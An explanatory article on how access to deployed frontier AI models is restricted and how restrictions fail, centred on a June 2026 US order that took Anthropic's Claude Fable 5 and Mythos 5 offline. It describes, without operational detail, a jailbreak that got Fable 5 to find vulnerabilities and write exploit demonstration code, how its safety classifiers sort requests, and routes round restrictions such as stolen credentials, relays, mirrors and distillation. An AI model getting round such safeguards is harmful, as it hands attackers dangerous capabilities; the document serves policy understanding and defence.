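# Bans on frontier AI models: how access to a deployed model is restricted, and how restrictions fail

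## What it means to ban a model that people already use

A ban on an AI model is a rule or decision that stops some or all people from using a model already in service. Both governments and the companies that make the models impose such bans. Most disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and businesses build them into their own software.

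Journalists use the word "ban" loosely, for both a government's order to a company and a company's choice of customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), wrote that the Commerce Department had "banned foreigners" from the models. Nine months earlier Anthropic had changed its terms of service to exclude companies under Chinese control, and the news site The Decoder covered that under the headline *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The two kinds of ban are very different in law, and people get around them in different ways. Knowing where a model physically runs and how a question reaches it helps to tell them apart.

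### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to produce the next fragment of the answer. It repeats the calculation for each fragment. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

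Most frontier models are hosted, which means that the weights stay on computers owned by the provider (the company that develops the model and offers it to users) or by a cloud company, and users only send requests. The provider can therefore change or withdraw a model without users having to install or return anything. On 25 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o. It withdrew the update four days later because the answers had become too agreeable.

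An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025 for teams that want to run a model on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the publication of an open one. After publication the developer can no longer choose who uses the model, monitor what they do with it or roll it back, and a repaired version helps only where people choose to install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has open models of its own and so has some reason to play the problem down. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power and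 expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can run or modify them.

A ban on a hosted model can take effect within hours. A ban on an open-weight model can stop official downloads and deter people who obey the law, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have. Nor can a ban retrieve leaked weights.

### The path of a request

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks a contract-review app whether a clause is enforceable. The clerk's browser sends the question to the app maker's server, which adds the app's own instructions and an API key, then sends the request on. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a hosted model, and the key is a long password that identifies the app maker's account. The request may go straight to the provider, or it may go through a reseller or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers.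 At the end of this route, a server checks the key, and a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests, may screen the text. The machines that hold the model's weights then compute an answer and send it back along the same route, while the weights stay on those machines.

The clerk is the app maker's customer, and the provider may never learn that the clerk exists. In *Deployment Corrections*, an early study of how developers could restrict deployed models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) noted that such indirect users are harder to identify than the provider's paying customers. To identify them, a provider needs app makers to check their customers and share the data.

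Developers are further removed from users who reach their models through a cloud platform. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, Amazon copies each developer's model software into accounts run by Amazon staff. Developers can't access those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and the model's answers. A developer that wants to bar a particular user there presumably has to ask Amazon.

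Many companies don't know how many of their systems call a particular model. After the June 2026 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to look beyond direct logins. Internal tools, sales platforms, coding software and autonomous agents could also call the suspended models, as could fallback rules that switch to another model when the first one fails.

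Each kind of restriction blocks this path at a different point. A national block does so near the user. Internet companies and app stores inside the country stop carrying the service, or the provider refuses connections that appear to come from there (geoblocking). Blocking a chatbot's website doesn't stop the clerk's contract-review app from working if the app calls the same model from a server abroad, unless the authorities block that route too.

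A procurement ban stops public bodies, and often their contractors, from buying or using a product. It works through purchasing rules and instructions to staff and does not block network access, so a civil servant barred from using a chatbot at work can still use it at home.

A provider that excludes a region checks customers at the account level. It can look at a customer's apparent location or run an identity check, which establishes who the customer is and sometimes who owns the company. In the clerk's case, the identity check covers only the app maker. Ownership matters because, as Anthropic described in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from regions it had already excluded kept using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

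Licence requirements and suspension orders can bind the provider or cloud company that controls access to the machines running the model. If that company cuts off access, no app or reseller can restore it, because requests no longer reach those machines. This kind of restriction is blunt because the company controls access by account, while an order about nationality requires it to distinguish between people. Greenberg Traurig observed that Anthropic disabled its two models for everyone rather than try to separate its users by nationality.

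Developers had milder tools than a ban long before 2026. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, admitting only approved users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, prohibiting certain uses and finally removing the model from the market. More drastic steps than removal are cutting power to the machines and destroying the model's files. They urged developers to prepare the milder steps because a full shutdown breaks customers' applications and in some industries could lead to deaths. They also expected shutdowns to get harder with time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anybody had built much on either. A shutdown is more disruptive for a company whose product has relied on a model for a year.

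### Seven things that people call a ban

| Restriction | Whom it binds | Who loses access | How access comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement: no transaction without the government's prior permission | Sellers, and others who would pass the controlled item on | Customers whom no licence covers | The government grants a licence or drops the rule |
| Order to suspend | The company that receives it | The people it covers, or everybody if the company can't tell them apart | The government lifts the order and the provider switches the model on again |
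| Request to delay or narrow a release | Nobody, formally | Everyone outside the chosen group | The provider widens the release |
| Procurement ban | Public bodies, often their contractors too | Staff, in their official work | The government repeals the rule or a court sets it aside |
| National block | The provider, or internet companies and app stores in the country | People in that country | The authorities lift it, sometimes after the provider changes its service |
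| Provider's exclusion of a region | Customers, through the terms of service | People in the region, and sometimes companies owned from there | The provider changes its terms |
| Retirement of a model | Nobody; the provider decides about its own product | Users of the product from which the model disappears | The provider restores it, if it still has the weights |

A licence requirement and an order to suspend are easy to confuse, because an official can use export law for both. A licence requirement is a standing rule with a procedure for getting approval. An order to suspend requires a particular company to stop, usually at once. Licence requirements also differ in whether they cover releasing a model or exporting it. A White House official told Axios in July 2026 that an executive order of 2 June ruled out any mandatory federal licence for releasing an AI model. Ten days after that order,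 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive, which was based on export controls.

Government requests are the hardest restrictions to classify. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company was starting small at the government's request and had told the government which companies were taking part. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted". Formally, then, the request was not binding. This made no practical difference to a company shut out of the preview, but anyone who wanted to challenge the decision would have had no order to take to court.

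All seven are reversible for a hosted model as long as somebody keeps the weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It retires old models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. A retired model can still be available to users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chatbot and, on request, to developers.

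### An ordinary retirement: GPT-4o

GPT-4o was for a long time the default model for most ChatGPT users. Its removal involved no government, which makes it a useful baseline for what happens when people lose a model they rely on.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), that OpenAI gave users no notice, and that once an account received GPT-5, it lost the old models and its old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI made the change partly to spare users a confusing menu of models, but many complained on Reddit that GPT-5 was worse at creative collaboration and emotional nuance, which some of them valued more than skill at coding.

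OpenAI gave way within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and on 12 August the release notes listed it as "back in the model picker for all paid users by default". Free users did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which it did. The company said that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not say whether that was a share of all users or only of paying users, the only ones for whom it had restored the model. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task) until 3 April,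 according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Voice and image features did not change. They run on models that have a similar base but that OpenAI counts as different.

Developers had a different timetable. The removal of August 2025 did not affect the API, and in January 2026 OpenAI again announced no API changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, already had a removal date of 17 February 2026, announced on 18 November 2025. Two other versions, from August and November 2024, remained available, and OpenAI did not give notice until 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. Developers will have had the model for eleven months longer than ChatGPT's ordinary subscribers. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to continue after a shutdown by reserving dedicated machines. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models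 through its own cloud, sets its own end dates. An anonymous answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2026), which is weak evidence, gave 31 March 2026 as the date for standard deployments of GPT-4o there.

A ChatGPT subscriber who missed GPT-4o could therefore have switched to another company's chat app that used the same model through the API. Willison thought it possible that "a small but determined rush" of people would do that. OpenAI had no reason to mind, because it was simplifying ChatGPT's model menu and the API customers were paying. If a government had wanted to stop people from using the model, leaving the API open would have defeated that purpose.

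### How a restriction fails

People who want to get past a restriction usually have no official way around it. The simplest method is to use shared or stolen credentials, such as the login or API key of somebody who still has access. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a company decides against keeping a dangerous model open to trusted customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

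A relay is an unofficial service that sells access to a hosted model by passing its users' requests through accounts that are not theirs. The provider sees a customer in a permitted country and has to infer from the pattern of requests that many people are using the account.

A mirror is a copy of the weights that someone other than the developer keeps or runs, so people can use it without going through the provider. Mirrors can exist only if the developer has published the weights or lost control of them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't require the weights. Another developer who had temporary access to a model can use distillation to keep some of its abilities after the access ends. Anthropic warns that a distilled model can reproduce frontier capabilities without equally strong safeguards.

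The last way is substitution, in which the user does the same work with another model. This may break no rule, and it gets easier as rival models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap holds, restricting a single frontier model delays a patient and well-equipped user by months. After that, the user can download a comparable model and run it where no provider can switch it off.

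## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night no customer could use either model, although the government's order concerned only foreign nationals.

Press accounts disagree about how long the outage lasted. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned two weeks after the order, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives roughly three weeks. The dates below follow Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the Commerce Department's letters as quoted by reporters.

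| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards | The public | The same partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic switches both models off by about 10 pm | No customer | No customer |
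| 26 June | A second letter frees Mythos 5 for listed organisations | No customer | More than 100 US institutions, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models | No customer until the next day | The listed institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic switches Fable 5 on again | The public | The listed institutions, with other partners to follow |

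Fable 5 was therefore offline for a little more than 18 days.

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and public agencies use the model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Anthropic added safety classifiers and other defences to stop users from drawing on the model's hacking skills, which it rates above those of any other model and all but the best human experts. Anyone who fully bypassed these defences would in effect have Mythos 5, so a gap in them worried officials more than it would have in a weaker model.

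The government knew about the release in advance, according to two sources on Anthropic's side of the dispute. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, in a report the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

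Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, and in April outsiders had gained access to an earlier Mythos model without permission. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces some of the distrust to the Glasswing membership list. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

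According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials had already decided they wanted to use export controls by the time Amazon called.

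### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs its models in the cloud. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

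It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

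Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration started early that day and spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". According to Herrera and Nolan, the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The fix Anthropic eventually shipped was a retrained classifier, which takes longer than an afternoon to produce, so in practice the company could only remove the models that day or refuse.

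*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic pointed out that other models could do the same things. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough.

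Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed an individual licence before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes this wording from a copy that Bloomberg saw. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. This was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as an order to stop because Anthropic held no licence that evening. Lawyers still dispute whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export.

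According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not give evidence for this, and Anthropic complained that he had not specified the problem.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

A provider can tell roughly where a request comes from by matching its internet address to a country, but it can't see the user's nationality. Suppose a French engineer on a short posting and an American colleague share an office in Boston and use the same company account. Their requests look alike, but under the order Anthropic could answer only the American.

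The legal definition of "foreign" makes it even harder to sort users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations treat as foreign anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic could therefore have served a French engineer who had settled in Boston as a lawful resident. But Lutnick's wording also covered exports to any destination, so Anthropic presumably could not have served an American on holiday in Lisbon.

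Geoblocking would have covered the holidaymaker but not the engineer on her short posting. An identity check might have caught her, but Anthropic would have had to check the identity documents of every user at once, including those who reached it through other companies' apps. Anthropic said it shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. With criminal penalties for mistakes, it is hard to see what else the company could have done that night, though two weeks' notice might have allowed a narrower restriction.

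The order also applied inside Anthropic, where many employees are foreign-born and need the models for their work. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco can count as sending it to that colleague's country.

### What stopped working, and for whom

Anthropic had to remove Fable 5 from its chatbot, its API, its programming tool Claude Code and its workplace assistant Claude Cowork. The model also ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Amazon, which had raised the alarm, lost the model on its cloud service along with everyone else, the Miami Herald reported.

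Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them. People using the chatbot could switch to Opus, but a program with Fable 5's name written into its code would have received an error unless its developers had prepared a fallback. Greenberg Traurig also advised customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on AI use based on nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to apply to its own users.

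Hard numbers on the damage are scarce. Anthropic described a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is how many could have used it, and Fable 5 had been out for less than four days. Most of the other evidence comes from politicians and journalists. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Shin (2026), in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, reports that the order hit South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined Glasswing. The loss was probably more serious for them than for someone trying out a new chatbot, since they had joined to find security holes in their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" but didn't measure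 by how much.

The order had a visible political effect in Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can unplug. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". They had a point, because the order cut off all European customers within hours without naming any of them or accusing them of anything.

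The evidence on how the order affected rival developers, who might have expected to gain users, consists of forecasts. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank expected bad news for US technology firms in general if the restriction proved more than temporary. Axios argued that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models, which government restrictions could limit. The restriction turned out to be short. OpenAI, the rival best placed to benefit, was also constrained because it was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

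### What Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing it down. According to Anthropic, the researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its first statement, on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. It did not mention the exploit code until its second statement.

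Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration produced it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order withheld nothing in Amazon's examples that a foreign intelligence service couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

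One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to build working ransomware at a demonstration that week. His account supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had added little, but it also raises concerns about the other models.

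The comparison covers only what Amazon's team found, not what a more determined team might have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also a little generous. Code that demonstrates an exploit is at least close to exploit development, which Anthropic put under "high-risk dual use" when it later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. Anthropic expects to block that category until it can better confirm who is asking.

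The list also helps to explain why such gaps appear. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same from the program's owner as from an attacker. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four groups. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. For now, they should also block high-risk work, such as breaking into systems, even for professional testers. They allow many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and nearly all clearly benign ones, such as ordinary debugging. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to refuse some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got through only requests within that margin.

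Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, working with the government. The new version blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers get the weaker model more often.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the only public source for their opinion, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk before the order, he pointed to the centre. If its researchers did think well of the original safeguards, it is harder to identify the technical defect the order was meant to correct.

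### The case for the order

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails between the consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks found the refusal strange for a company that advertised its concern for safety and had lobbied for treating Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos is a cyberweapon, it is hard to deny that a bypass letting people use it is serious.

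Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude, telling Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. Some outsiders agreed that the company had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

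The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Such a group could have used the model's answers for distillation. But the basis for the suspicion is unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak.

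There is a reasonable argument for acting fast. On 12 June officials had a report from one team that had worked on a new model for at most a few days. They could not know whether the gap in the model's safeguards was wider than Amazon's researchers had found. A hosted model can be restored in a day, while a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may do irreversible damage. These reasons support a short pause for all users. They give weaker support to a nationality rule with no end date, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Fear of foreign military intelligence using the model is a much better reason for an export control, but it would apply to any sufficiently capable model, jailbroken or not.

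### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic mainly objected to the standard the government appeared to be applying, that one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model. Narrow jailbreaks unlock one kind of answer in particular circumstances. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is open to them and that perfect resistance is probably impossible, so no developer could release a model under that standard. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, would be more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5, although the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses.

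Anthropic's conclusion follows if the government would treat every model that way, but an official told Axios that it would not. In the administration's view, no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and only models at that level or above would need to go through the government before release. This narrows Anthropic's objection but doesn't dispose of it, because other developers were heading for the same level and their models would have narrow jailbreaks too. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at one stage insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, a standard that would have kept every model of Mythos's class off the market. They eventually settled for less, accepting a classifier that misses a small fraction of attempts at the technique it was built to stop.

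Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Several members of Congress later made similar objections. Kessler confirmed to them that the order had gone through no interagency review, and said the law did not require one for a letter of this kind. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

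Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. This may be the most lasting objection. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness to the developer, as safety specialists want testers to do, and the product went offline three days after its release. Companies that find weaknesses in a partner's model may now be more careful about whom they tell.

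### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials almost daily. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse by the Tuesday. It began to ease on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were on the approved list, including major companies and government agencies.

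The second letter also avoided the problem that had caused the total shutdown. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could now check which organisation held an account against the list, instead of having to identify each user. Everyone off the list still had no access, Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

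On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. "A license is no longer required," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, according to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

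Anthropic set out its own version of the commitments the same day:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will get the safeguards as well, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the repairs for independent testing.
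- It will set up teams for joint research and reserve computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this formalised what Anthropic already did, and much of it resembles the voluntary scheme in the president's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. After Lutnick's warning, the scheme is less voluntary for Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

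Fable 5 returned on 1 July to Anthropic's chatbot, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, with the three cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible. Most paying subscribers could use up to half their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy credits after that. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. It no longer required an export licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could use it.

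### A scale for the next jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about one word. Sacks called the bypass serious and Anthropic called it narrow, and they had no agreed way to measure it. After the return Anthropic published a draft scale for doing so, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It grades a jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is supposed to be several times worse than the one below. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Four criteria produce the grade:

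- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A high score means that it would speed up even an expert.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
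- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example when a narrow technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get that zero, since weaker models did everything it had made Fable 5 do. An official who distrusted those tests would score it differently.

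Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers don't sign a secrecy agreement and may tell other affected companies. However, the channel pays nothing and covers only hacking.

The draft's worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have scored as severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores zero, because every scanner now detects it. This scoring makes sense for measuring how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but it also means that grades will fall as rival models improve, even as attackers can do more harm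 with any of them.

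## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

When a customer in Paris used Fable 5, the weights stayed on a server, and only a question and an answer crossed the border. In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless treated this access as an export that needed a licence. If he was wrong, the Commerce Department had no power under the export rules to cut off ordinary users, however dangerous the model was. No court has ruled on the point, because the customer that sued dropped its case once the models came back.

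### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can add a control by publishing a rule, but an "is informed" letter is quicker. In such a letter, the bureau confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. The bureau had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026).

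Sending a letter also requires fewer approvals than granting a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, S&P Global reported. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a licence requirement alone.

But a letter can require a licence only for an export or transfer that the regulations already cover. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter covered taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. All four involve handing over the model, and it is doubtful that an ordinary user ever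 receives it.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau demand a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The definition of military-intelligence use is narrow, covering only items that help such an agency develop, produce, operate or repair weapons and other listed military goods. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little to gain from Lutnick's instructions on how to apply.

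It is hard to justify a rule that covers Canadians and Danes under this regulation. The best defence is that the regulation applies to the named countries' agencies "wherever located", and a Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Lisbon without Anthropic ever knowing. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds, covering every foreign person whatever their country or purpose, as "without precedent". The word "specific" would also mean little if it allowed a ban on exports to everyone.

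Lutnick's other authority, a section of the 2018 act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), suits a letter much better. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (as reproduced by LegalFix), and it has no list of countries. However, it applies only to technology that the government has identified under the preceding subsection. That subsection requires a regular process, led by the President together with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, to identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period, according to the text on Justia.

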